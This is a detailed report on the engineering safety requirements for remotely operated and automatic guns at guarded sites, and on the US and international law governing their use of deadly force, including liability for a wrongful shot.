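The principle that no single event may fire the weapon should also apply once the gun is armed. But it appears in the section on scope and purpose, and the acceptance tests only have to show that the system meets the numbered specifications, so they may not check it. A careful buyer would therefore ask what a single fault could do at each stage, including the last.

Several specifications reduce the risk of an unintended shot while the gun is armed. The designer must protect the switches against accidental activation, and each switch must have the same single function whatever state the weapon is in. The screen must show clearly when the gun is ready to fire, and the operator must have a control that puts the weapon's own safety back on. The operator can also shorten the period of danger by arming the gun late, but arming takes time he may not have.

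The gun must also be unable to fire when nobody can see what it is pointing at. Electrical interlocks must block a shot unless the system is "operationally deployed", meaning that it has power, its enclosure is open, and its cameras and control station are working. The gun must reach that state with its safeties on, so that opening the enclosure never makes it ready to fire.

Software that controls any of the three commands counts as safety-critical. It may contain only the functions it needs, and it must withstand power surges and accidental changes. The standard recommends but does not require that buyers check for leftover or malicious code, so a vendor could meet every specification without anyone outside the company having checked.

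### When the power or the link fails

If a gun loses power or communication, it must default to a safe configuration, with safeties on at both the control station and the weapon. When power or communication returns, the gun must stay safe and keep pointing in the same direction. This prevents it from restarting armed and firing because of a decision someone made before the failure.

The equipment at the weapon must engage the safety on its own if the link fails, because the control station can no longer send the order. The standard leaves the method to the designer. Remote machinery commonly relies on a regular signal from the control station and shuts itself down if the signal stops for a set time. For a loss of power, the designer can use a spring that pushes the safety on and an electromagnet that holds it off. When the power fails, the magnet releases and the spring engages the safety.

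Low power can cause more problems than a complete power loss, because some circuits may keep working after others have stopped. The control station must therefore warn the operator when power falls to a level that could impair the safety equipment.

A slow link can be as dangerous as a broken one. If the picture reaches the operator half a second late, a man running across it at five metres a second is two and a half metres from where the screen shows him, and somebody else may be standing where the operator is aiming. The standard requires the designer to work out whether the expected delay could be unsafe and, if so, to make the system go safe. It gives two ways to do this: treat excessive delay as a lost link, or cancel commands that arrive too late.

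The following table traces an invented failure through the clauses.

| Seconds | Event | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A fence sensor trips and turns the gun towards the alarm. The safeties stay on, because no operator ordered the movement. | 5.8.4 |
| 8 | An operator takes control. The mount now rejects commands from anybody else. | 5.8.3 |
| 15 | He enables and arms the gun, and the screen shows that it is ready to fire. | 5.2.3, 5.7.2 |
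| 20 | The delay on the link passes the safe limit. The system treats the link as lost and puts the safeties on. | 5.8.9, 5.2.2 |
| 21 | The operator, who has not noticed, presses the fire button. The gun does not fire, and the system reports that the command failed. | 4.14, 5.9.2 |
| 40 | The link recovers. The gun stays where it was pointing, with its safeties on. | 5.2.2 |
| 45 | The operator finds the man again and releases the safeties. He still has to command a shot. | 4.14, 5.2.3 |

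A badly designed system could store the command from the press at 21 seconds and carry it out at 45 seconds, as soon as the operator released the safeties. By then the man might have put his hands up. Cancelling late commands would prevent this, but the standard allows a system to treat the link as lost instead, so a buyer would do well to ask for both.

The gun provides no protection for the 25 seconds between the failure and the operator releasing the safeties again. The standard permits this gap but includes measures to make it rare. Wireless systems must resist interference, jamming and takeover by unauthorised people. The standard only recommends backup power for important fixed guns and their control stations, perhaps because a lack of it makes a site less secure without making the gun more likely to shoot someone by accident.

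### Where the gun can point and who controls it

Some places should never be in the line of fire, whatever the operator does. Every gun must accept physical stops that keep the mount from turning or tilting past limits the site sets, and it must let the site program no-fire zones. The designer may add limit switches, which stop the mount electrically.

A steel stop is more dependable than a programmed zone because it still works when the software has crashed, but it is less precise. If a gatehouse stands in the middle of a gun's arc, a simple stop can protect it only by leaving all the ground on one side uncovered, while a programmed zone can exclude just the gatehouse. The standard requires only that stops can be added, although its advice to buyers favours using them where a gun doesn't need its full range of movement.

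Both methods protect places, so a clerk inside the gatehouse is safe from the gun, but the zone no longer protects him if he walks out into open ground.

Another hazard is that a nuisance alarm could automatically swing a loaded gun towards a deer or a groundskeeper. The safeties must therefore stay on while a sensor moves the mount by itself. If the operator accepts the movement first, it counts as his own under the standard, and the safeties are not required.

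This distinction fits newer software less well. An operator might select a man on the screen and let the software keep the gun on him as he runs. The operator started the tracking, but the software controls every later movement of the gun, including any jump to a different man who crosses the picture. The 2008 text covers only a sensor that turns the mount, so it is unclear whether the safeties should engage in this case. It would help if a revision could settle that.

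The standard allows only one operator to command a mount at a time, because if two stations could control it at once, one operator could arm the gun while another was testing a trigger. The safeties that engage when an operator gives up control also engage when control passes to another station, so the new operator always receives the gun unarmed and must decide for himself whether to arm it.

An operator with several guns can also lose track of which one his joystick is moving, so the control station must show which mounts he controls and which he has armed. He must decide on each target individually. If he could approve a list of targets at once, a gun might fire on someone who had since surrendered. However, the standard sets no minimum time for each decision, so he could approve three targets with three quick presses and still comply.

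Many of the remaining clauses deal with less dramatic accidents, and most of these could happen on an ordinary working day.

| Hazard | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Somebody starts the mount from the control room while a technician is working on it | A lock on the power supply, and a local control that shuts out every other station |
| A technician plugs a cable into the wrong socket after a repair | Connectors that fit only their own sockets |
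| The gun shoots away from the aiming mark after a change of weapon | A way to check that the sights and the weapon line up |
| Recoil or vibration blurs the picture | A sighting system that lets the operator identify targets while tracking, aiming and firing |
| The enclosure jams half open | The movement stops and the operator gets a warning |
| A rangefinder's laser injures somebody's eyes during an exercise | A mechanical lockout or blocking device on any laser that is not eye-safe |
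| Radio or electromagnetic interference reaches the firing circuits | No unintentional firing when exposed to it |

The buyer must approve a test plan and then witness or conduct the tests before accepting the gun. The standard advises sites to keep a log of logons, maintenance and performance tests after that, and to put the word "ROWS" in the title of any malfunction report so that other sites can find it. These habits are sensible, and they would also give the people revising the standard a record of real faults, which its original writers do not seem to have had.

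### Emergency stops on guns and robots

A remote gun must have an emergency stop that disables the mount, halts all moving parts and prevents the firing sequence from starting. A person has to reset the stop by hand, which keeps the machine from restarting while somebody is still in its way.

The clause does not specify where the button goes. The lock on the power supply protects the technician, but a visitor who finds a barrel pointing at him may have to rely on somebody in the control room to press the button. The button also cannot undo a shot, and a machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute fires ten in the second an operator might take to react to a mistake.

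For the manual reset, the gun standard relies on NFPA 79, the American electrical standard for industrial machinery. NFPA 79 and its international counterpart, IEC 60204-1, sort stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts or falls to a halt.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

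An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power could move again. Category 0 cuts power at once, while category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop first. Category 0 suits a slow wheeled robot on a flat floor, but it would make a robot dog collapse, perhaps down a flight of stairs. Category 1 is better for the dog because it can sit down before losing power. The gun standard incorporates the requirements of NFPA 79, so the same choice applies to the mount.

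Factory robots often stop for people when there is no emergency. According to New Equipment Digest's *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 U.S. Standard Updates Safety Rules for Industrial Robots*, the revised American standard now calls one such function "monitored standstill". The motors keep their power while a safety system checks that the robot is not moving. The revision also treats cybersecurity as a safety factor, since an intruder in the network could move the arm. The standard covers only industrial robots, but the same concerns apply to a patrol robot in a car park.

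### Safety rules for unarmed robots

Engineers of unarmed robots can draw on functional safety, a more general discipline in which they determine how reliably a protective function must work and then provide evidence that it does. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The designer identifies a hazard, such as a robot running into a pedestrian, and defines a safety function that prevents it, such as stopping when a scanner detects someone ahead. The risk determines which of four safety integrity levels the function must reach. A higher level allows fewer dangerous failures and requires more rigorous design and testing.

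ISO 13849 applies similar thinking to the control systems of machines. Its 2023 edition grades safety functions from performance level a, the weakest, to e. Level d, which often applies to mobile machines, requires that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours of operation on average. A robot that patrols day and night runs for 8,760 hours a year, so at that limit its stopping function would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. An operator with 100 such robots would expect a failure roughly every 14 months. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the robot's way at the time.

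Designers commonly reach the higher levels by using two channels that check each other, so the robot can still stop after a fault in one. The three commands for a gun are similar, but the gun standard requires less proof. It lists IEC 61508 only as a reference, so a gun can comply without any safety integrity level.

Functional safety standards describe how to build a dependable safety function. Standards for particular kinds of robot are more specific about which functions a machine needs, but they don't suit guard robots well. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people, and addresses hazards such as collisions, instability and batteries. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour and robots for military or public-force use. MDARS, the patrol robot in Nevada, can drive at 20 miles an hour, or about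 32 kilometres an hour, so its speed alone excludes it. ISO has been working on a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally.

UL 3300, a North American standard, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It deals with electric shock, fire, moving parts and how a mobile robot behaves around people. It probably suits a slow wheeled robot that patrols a lobby or shopping centre better than the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does, though neither standard is mainly about guarding.

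### Choosing the right target

An unarmed robot can be safe around people without knowing who they are. If its scanner detects someone ahead, it should stop, whether that person is an intruder or an employee. Engineers can test this by putting dummies in front of the robot and measuring how far away it stops.

No single response suits everyone an armed system might detect, because the right action depends on who the person is and what he is doing. Neither the standards for unarmed robots nor the one for remote guns sets a test for whether a system chooses the right action. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm from a system that works as designed but misreads its surroundings, so engineers can at least write rules for this kind of error. However, a car that misreads a scene can often brake, while a gun guarding plutonium has no fallback with equally little risk.

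The gun standard requires the picture to stay steady enough for the operator to identify targets, and he must be able to adjust its brightness. It sets no minimum level of detail at a given distance and no minimum time to look, and it doesn't require a loudspeaker for challenging the person. A second person's approval to enable the system is optional. Training must cover safe operation and maintenance, but the decision to shoot depends on the site's own training and the law.

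An operator who mistook the maintenance worker with the pipe for an attacker could therefore kill him without any breach of the standard. The emergency stop would not help, because an operator who thought he was right would have no reason to press it.

The acceptance tests would not have exposed this risk, since they check the equipment against its specifications. To measure it, a site would have to show its operators a mixture of attackers and employees under realistic time pressure, and count how often the operators fired at employees and how often they let an attacker through.

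## The law on deadly force by guards, devices and robots

An operator who shoots the maintenance worker with the pipe may face a homicide charge even if he followed every engineering rule. His guilt depends mostly on what he reasonably believed when he fired. Judges developed that test for people holding guns, but it also works for an operator using a joystick, because he too decides to fire. It works much less well for a gun that fires by itself, where the closest precedents are cases about traps.

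### Guards at weapons plants and at reactors

Guards at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites follow a federal regulation, 10 CFR 1047.7, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025. It defines deadly force as force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily harm. A guard may use it only in "extreme necessity", when lesser means have failed or are not reasonably available, and only on one of five grounds:

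- to protect himself from what he reasonably believes is imminent danger of death or serious harm
- to prevent a serious offence that puts other people in such danger, such as blowing up an occupied building
- to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorised control of a nuclear weapon
- to prevent the same things happening to special nuclear material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, in quantities of Category II (the second-highest of the department's four grades) or greater
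- to catch somebody who he reasonably believes has committed one of these offences, or who poses a significant threat of death or serious harm unless caught at once.

The grounds for using deadly force to protect weapons and material do not require danger to any particular person because, according to a footnote, the department considers all the listed offences to pose a significant threat of death or serious harm. A guard therefore doesn't have to determine whether an intruder in the vault intends to build a bomb. The rule for guards at the department's petroleum reserve, given in FindLaw's *Exercise of arrest authority*, is different and refers to an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm.

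Guards at commercial reactors work under 10 CFR 73.55, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, as of July 2026). Each plant must train its armed guards to resist sabotage with enough force to counter the force directed at them. That includes deadly force if a guard reasonably believes it is necessary to defend himself or others, or if state or federal law allows it in other circumstances. The rule does not list protecting the reactor as a separate ground for deadly force.

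| Situation, if nothing less would work | Energy Department guard | Commercial reactor guard |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker shoots at the guard | May shoot | May shoot |
| An intruder is about to blow up an occupied building | May shoot | May shoot, in defence of others |
| An unarmed intruder is about to steal or sabotage nuclear material | May shoot if the quantity is Category II or greater | Depends on state law and on whether the act endangers others |
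| A trespasser runs away empty-handed and threatens nobody | May not shoot | May not shoot in most states |

The nuclear industry has long disliked having to rely on state law. In about 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied by letter to Carl Walske, then head of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, who had questioned the legal basis for requiring guards to be ready to use deadly force and wanted a federal law to settle what they could do. Some states have since passed laws that partly settle the question. Arizona's, for example, lets armed guards at nuclear power stations use deadly force to prevent certain serious crimes there.

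A remote operator has a weaker claim to self-defence than a guard on the spot, because the intruder usually can't hurt him. At a reactor, he would have to justify deadly force as defence of others, unless state law gave him another ground. This is easy to show if the attackers are shooting at his colleagues. If a lone saboteur is walking towards a pump, the people in danger may be townspeople who would breathe radioactive material hours later, and lawyers could argue about whether that danger is imminent enough to justify shooting him.

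Energy Department guards must also give a warning, such as an order to halt, before they shoot when feasible, and they may not fire warning shots. The department's 2008 standard for remote guns does not require a loudspeaker. If a site has not bought one, its operator could truthfully say that he had no feasible way to warn anybody.

The reactor rule also limits how far a plant can replace guards with guns. Every plant must have at least ten armed responders inside its protected area at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with that role. If security equipment fails, the plant must provide equivalent protection in its place. The minimum of ten is not absolute, because the NRC can approve alternatives that protect equally well.

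### Fleeing suspects and the protection of life

The leading American case on deadly force is *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis police officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, as he climbed a fence to escape. The officer was reasonably sure that the boy was unarmed, but state law let police use any necessary force to stop a fleeing felon. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures. An officer may shoot a fleeing suspect only if he has probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone, and he must give a warning where feasible.

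The Energy Department's footnote brings its rule closer to *Garner* by treating anyone who tries to steal a weapon or bomb material as a significant threat. That is reasonable for an armed team carrying plutonium to a truck, but harder to defend for unarmed protesters like the peace activists who broke into Y-12 in 2012. The footnote doesn't settle such cases, because the guard must still reasonably judge that deadly force is necessary and that lesser means would not be enough.

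*Garner*'s limits on deadly force apply to the government and people acting for it. A private guard at a commercial reactor is usually subject to state criminal and tort law instead, although many states have similar limits.

Courts judge police by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and they make allowances for split-second decisions made in danger. A remote operator may get less allowance. Sandia's Steve Scott argued that an operator who is out of danger makes better decisions, and a prosecutor could use the same argument to say the operator had less excuse for a bad one. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider everything leading up to a shooting, not only the moment of threat. This could make it easier to introduce evidence of how long the operator watched and whether he tried to challenge the person.

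The United Nations' 1990 *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* are stricter about killing. They permit officers to use firearms against a grave threat to life, but to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers must identify themselves and give a warning, with time to comply, unless the delay would be too dangerous or clearly pointless. The principles are not a treaty, and they cover officials with police powers, so they don't directly bind a private reactor guard. Shooting someone to save a valuable object would violate them, but a guard who shot to stop a nuclear explosion would have a good defence.

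### Machine guns for reactor guards

A private company generally cannot own a machine gun made after May 1986. In 2005 Congress added section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make exceptions for nuclear sites, and the commission issued the rule implementing it in March 2023. An eligible plant may apply for "enhanced weapons", meaning machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and short-barrelled shotguns. It may also ask for its guards to be exempt from state and local laws that would ban their weapons, whether or not it applies for enhanced weapons. The commission's weapons rules are in Part 73 of its regulations, and eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* lists section 161A among the sources of authority for that part.

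A reactor operator that wanted machine guns on remote mounts, like those at Y-12, would need this approval. A semi-automatic rifle on the same mount would not count as an enhanced weapon. Neither the approval nor the exemption gives guards new legal grounds to shoot. The training rule on deadly force still refers them to self-defence, defence of others and applicable law, so state law still largely governs when they can fire a machine gun, even though their employer may have a federal right to install it.

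### Spring guns and lethal fences

In 1967 Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty Iowa farmhouse that people kept breaking into. They boarded up windows and put up no-trespassing signs, and then Edward fastened a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height but lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and jars to take, opened the door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg.

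Katko sued, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), even though Katko had admitted to theft. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure a trespasser merely to protect property, either in person or through a device. The Brineys would have had no right to shoot Katko if they had been in the bedroom, so they were liable when their device shot him.

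An older rule in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, lets an owner use a device to inflict force that he could lawfully have used in person. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the rule in criminal cases. Ceballos had rigged a pistol to his garage door, and it shot a 16-year-old in the face. The court reasoned that a person who was present might realise he didn't need to shoot, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and could just as easily kill a child or a firefighter.

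The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, also rejects lethal devices for protecting property. Section 3.06(5) justifies a device only if all three conditions hold:

- The owner did not design it to cause death or serious injury, and does not know that it creates a substantial risk of either.
- Using it is reasonable in the circumstances as he believes them to be.
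- People customarily use such devices for the purpose, or he takes reasonable care to tell likely intruders about it.

A warning sign therefore helps the owner of a barbed-wire fence but does not make a spring gun lawful. However, the section covers only the protection of property. The operator of a nuclear site would argue that its gun protects lives, and so falls under the code's rules on defending other people. Those rules require someone to believe that force is immediately necessary, and when a machine fires by itself, nobody has formed that belief about the particular intruder.

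Prisons are the main exception. California installed a lethal electric fence at Calipatria State Prison in 1993 and later built them at many other prisons. The fence kills anyone who touches it, without an officer deciding at that moment to use force. It also killed so many birds that the state had to add netting. These fences have stayed in use for decades, partly because they let prisons leave guard towers unstaffed.

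The law tolerates the prison fence but not the Brineys' shotgun for several reasons. The state builds the fence openly, under its power to hold convicted prisoners, and many states have long let guards shoot to stop an escape. The fence stands between two ordinary fences with warning signs, so a child or a firefighter is very unlikely to touch it by accident. It also harms only people who touch it, and a prisoner has to climb another fence first. A gun that covers a yard has none of these physical limits unless the site builds them around it.

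The Energy Department's safety standard for lethal denial systems covers their engineering, so a site would still need legal authority to kill someone with one.

### A spring gun with better sensors?

A sentry gun in automatic mode looks legally much like the Brineys' trap. Its owner loads it, aims it at an approach and leaves it to shoot whoever sets off a sensor. The sentry gun uses a camera instead of a wire, but in both cases the owner decided to shoot before he knew who was coming.

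Defenders of automatic guns can reply that the court in *Ceballos* objected to devices that cannot discriminate, and that modern devices are able to. The SGR-A1 could reportedly warn people and recognise a surrender, and future software might also recognise a uniform, a child or a weapon. If a gun made fewer mistakes than a frightened guard, it would seem perverse to ban it because of an injury caused by a shotgun tied to a bed in 1967.

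The ability to warn is an improvement. Katko did not know there was a gun behind the door, while a man who is clearly ordered to stop can do so if he hears the order, understands it and has enough time. Discrimination helps less, because the legal tests depend on more than what a person looks like. To satisfy the Energy Department's rule, the gun would need to determine whether the man is about to steal Category II material or is lost, and whether guards are close enough to stop him without a shot.

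Human guards also infer intentions from appearances, and they make mistakes. But a guard can explain afterwards what he saw and believed, and a jury can decide whether his belief was reasonable. With an automatic gun, the jury would have to consider the belief of whoever switched it on, perhaps hours earlier. That belief would have to be something like "anybody who comes through this door tonight is an attacker", which is rarely reasonable at a site where electricians and night cleaners work.

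Using an automatic gun might be reasonable for a few minutes. Suppose armed attackers are already inside a building, the site has accounted for every employee, and a supervisor turns on the gun in the corridor to a sealed vault. The gun would then resemble the prison fence, since almost anybody who reached it would be an attacker. The reply to the spring-gun argument is much stronger here than for routine guarding, although a firefighter or hostage could still walk into the corridor.

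The owner would also bear more of the risk of a mistake. Under the *Restatement* rule, using a device is privileged only if the intruder was in fact someone the owner could lawfully have shot. A guard who shoots someone after reasonably mistaking a pipe for a rifle may have a defence, but an owner whose trap shoots the same person does not. If courts applied this rule to automatic guns, a site that bought one could lose more lawsuits than before, even if the gun made fewer errors than its guards.

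No American appeals court appears to have decided whether an autonomous gun is a spring gun, but some state statutes are broad enough to raise the question. Michigan, for example, makes it a crime to set a spring gun or similar firing device and leave it, except in the immediate presence of a competent person. If the gun kills someone, the crime is manslaughter. A court would have to decide whether a supervisor watching from a control room half a mile away counts as present, and might well consider whether the supervisor had time to stop the shot.

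### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Military guards have a more specific rule, Directive 3000.09, which applies to the whole US Department of Defense and so covers the Air Force's remote guns at missile bases. It does not cover the Energy Department's guns at Y-12 or any gun at a commercial reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012.

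The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A gun that selects and engages its own targets is therefore autonomous even if a human supervises it and can stop it.

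The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. All systems must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that could cover a commander's decision to switch the weapon on. The main restriction is that three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

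Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. The exemption most relevant to guarding is for supervised autonomous weapons that defend an installation with people in it against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. It covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment such as missiles or drones. The 2012 version more plainly allowed supervised systems to defend manned installations but barred them from selecting humans as targets.

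| System at a military base | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A remote gun whose operator selects every target | No senior review |
| A supervised gun that selects incoming drones in a fast or mass attack | No senior review |
| A supervised gun that selects people at the fence | Senior review before development and before service |
| A gun with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Senior review, unless its autonomous mode fits an exemption |
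| A system that selects people and sprays them with an irritant by itself | Senior review |
| An unarmed patrol robot | Not covered |

The Super aEgis II would probably need approval even if a base intended to use it only in its human-in-the-loop mode, because it has other modes. A flow chart in the directive makes this less certain, since it exempts a system "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

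Despite the directive's limit on human targets, a service that wanted a gun to shoot people at the fence automatically could ask for approval. In urgent cases, officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. Under the directive, choosing a person as a target is still more serious than choosing a drone.

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may also find, rank and track people and choose when to fire, as long as an operator decides which individual or specific group to engage. The Energy Department's standard is stricter because it requires a human command to fire. If a man raises his hands after the operator has selected him, an operator under that standard can withhold the command, but with automatic timing the operator would have to cancel before the weapon fired.

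The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This test works well for a gun that fires at a group of drones for half a minute, but a gun aimed at one employee may cause unacceptable damage with its first shot.

### The 2026 revision

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline for the update was 3 September, which matches the early September date given in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

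No revised directive appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or changed its practice without publishing anything.

Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a quick revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* is milder, arguing that the categories are sound but people often confuse them, and that the update is a chance to tighten the definitions. For guarding bases, the most important word is "materiel" in the exemption for static defence. If the Pentagon removed it, a service could deploy, without senior review under the directive, a supervised gun that selects people as targets.

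Congress might limit what the Pentagon can do with autonomous weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject. These rules will be binding only if the final act includes them.

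The Pentagon wants many more unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date when a new command for these systems will begin initial operations. The memo mainly covers combat drones, but cheap autonomous weapons made for war could also end up guarding bases.

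### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, had asked them to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. An expert group had already agreed on elements such an instrument could contain.

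The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November without agreeing on binding rules. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

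The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those whose effects are unpredictable. Such a ban would prohibit a gun that selects intruders by itself, at least in war. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions.

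But humanitarian law and the convention both apply to armed conflict, where a soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier without waiting for him to threaten anybody. This is why Velez-Green's argument for a sentry gun depended heavily on the Korean border having no civilians. A guard at a power station in peacetime has to follow the rules on self-defence and policing. Even a binding protocol might therefore leave automatic guns at civilian sites to national law, though a ban could make such guns harder to buy.

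### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot five Dallas police officers dead and then held out for hours in a college building. When negotiations failed, police put about a pound of explosive on the robot's arm, drove it close to him and set off the charge. A grand jury later declined to indict the officers involved in killing Johnson.

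The robot made no decisions, so legally it resembles a ROWS more than a sentry gun. Johnson had killed people and was still threatening to kill more, which is the kind of threat *Garner* requires. It is harder to say whether the police needed to kill him at that moment, since he was cornered and the robot let them stay out of his line of fire. The police argued that any other approach would have exposed officers to grave danger. A site with remote guns could face the same question if an attacker was trapped in a room with nothing to steal or sabotage.

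A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get local government approval for their policies on military equipment, including some robots. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was adequate. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use them to carry explosives.

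After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, banning lethal use and sending the question back to a committee. The approved policy had kept a human in control of the robot and required senior officers to authorise the force, so opponents were objecting to more than autonomy. Some feared that police would kill more readily if they could do it from a safe distance, the opposite of Steve Scott's argument. Neither side had much evidence, because Dallas was the only American case.

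### The makers' pledge and state laws

In October 2022, six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. They said they would review customers' intended uses where possible, and that they did not object to existing technology that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

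The pledge is voluntary and binds only the companies that signed. Ghost Robotics, whose Vision 60 patrols some data centres, did not sign. In 2021, another company displayed a rifle mounted on a Ghost Robotics robot at a military trade show. A signatory also can't fully control a robot after selling it. In 2024, the Chinese army exercised with rifle-carrying robot dogs that observers identified as Unitree models, though Unitree said it did not sell to the military. For a data centre that buys a Spot, the pledge probably means the maker won't help arm it, but a buyer who wanted an armed robot could buy from another company.

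Laws on armed drones are more common than laws on armed ground robots. Nevada, Oregon and Wisconsin are among the states that restrict or ban weapons on drones. North Dakota bars its police from arming drones with lethal weapons but does not bar less-lethal ones. Since 2018, federal law has also forbidden operating a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. Massachusetts legislators have considered a bill, supported by Boston Dynamics, against arming ground robots.

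In most states, a private company that put a gun on a patrol robot would mainly be subject to the general laws on firearms, homicide and traps. Under those laws, mounting a remotely fired gun on a robot does not in itself make the gun illegal, but letting it fire by itself in a car park would be very risky legally.

### Who answers for a wrongful shot

If a remotely operated gun kills the maintenance worker, his family could blame the operator, whoever runs the site, or the gun's maker. Which of them the family would most likely blame depends on how the shot happened.

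If the operator chose to fire, he is the first suspect. In most states a reasonable mistake about an attack is a defence to homicide, so he may go free if the pipe looked like a rifle on his screen. If his belief was honest but careless, many states would convict him of a lesser crime than murder. A guard carrying out federal duties may also be immune from state prosecution if he did no more than was necessary and proper.

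The site can be liable even if no prosecutor charges the operator. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and a jury could also find the site itself careless for buying poor cameras, training people badly or giving one operator too many guns to control. People can sue the federal government for negligence only within limits. They cannot sue it over the acts of independent contractors, which run most Energy Department sites, or over many policy decisions, which might include the choice to install remote guns at all.

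The maker is the obvious defendant if a faulty circuit or software error caused the gun to fire without a command. It is harder to hold the maker responsible if an operator mistakenly decided to fire, because the gun worked as commanded. The victim's family would have to show a design defect, such as a delayed video feed or a confusing display, or a failure to warn buyers about a known limitation.

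A maker that sells to the government has an extra defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter with an allegedly defective escape hatch, the Supreme Court set three conditions for it. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the maker must have warned the government about any dangers known to the maker but not to the government. The Energy Department's gun standard often leaves the method to the designer, so following it may not be enough to establish the defence. For example, if the government never considered which of the three firing commands to hard-wire, the maker might have to defend that choice as its own.

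A new EU directive expands makers' liability by counting software as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective recognition program could sue its developer without proving negligence, but would still have to prove the defect and that it caused the injury.

Blaming the supervisor is much less convincing when the gun is automatic, because he may have had no real chance to stop the shot, even though his name is on the duty roster. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a system he barely controlled. *Katko* instead supports blaming whoever set the device, which here means the site and the managers who put it in automatic mode. That seems fairer, and it gives them a reason to make sure the supervisor has time to intervene.

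To prove any of these claims, the family would need to know what was on the screen, how old the picture was, and which commands arrived and when. The logs that the 2008 standard recommends might not be detailed enough to distinguish a slip of the finger from a short circuit. At a nuclear site, much of the remaining evidence may also be secret.

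## What calculation shows about faults, false alarms and seconds

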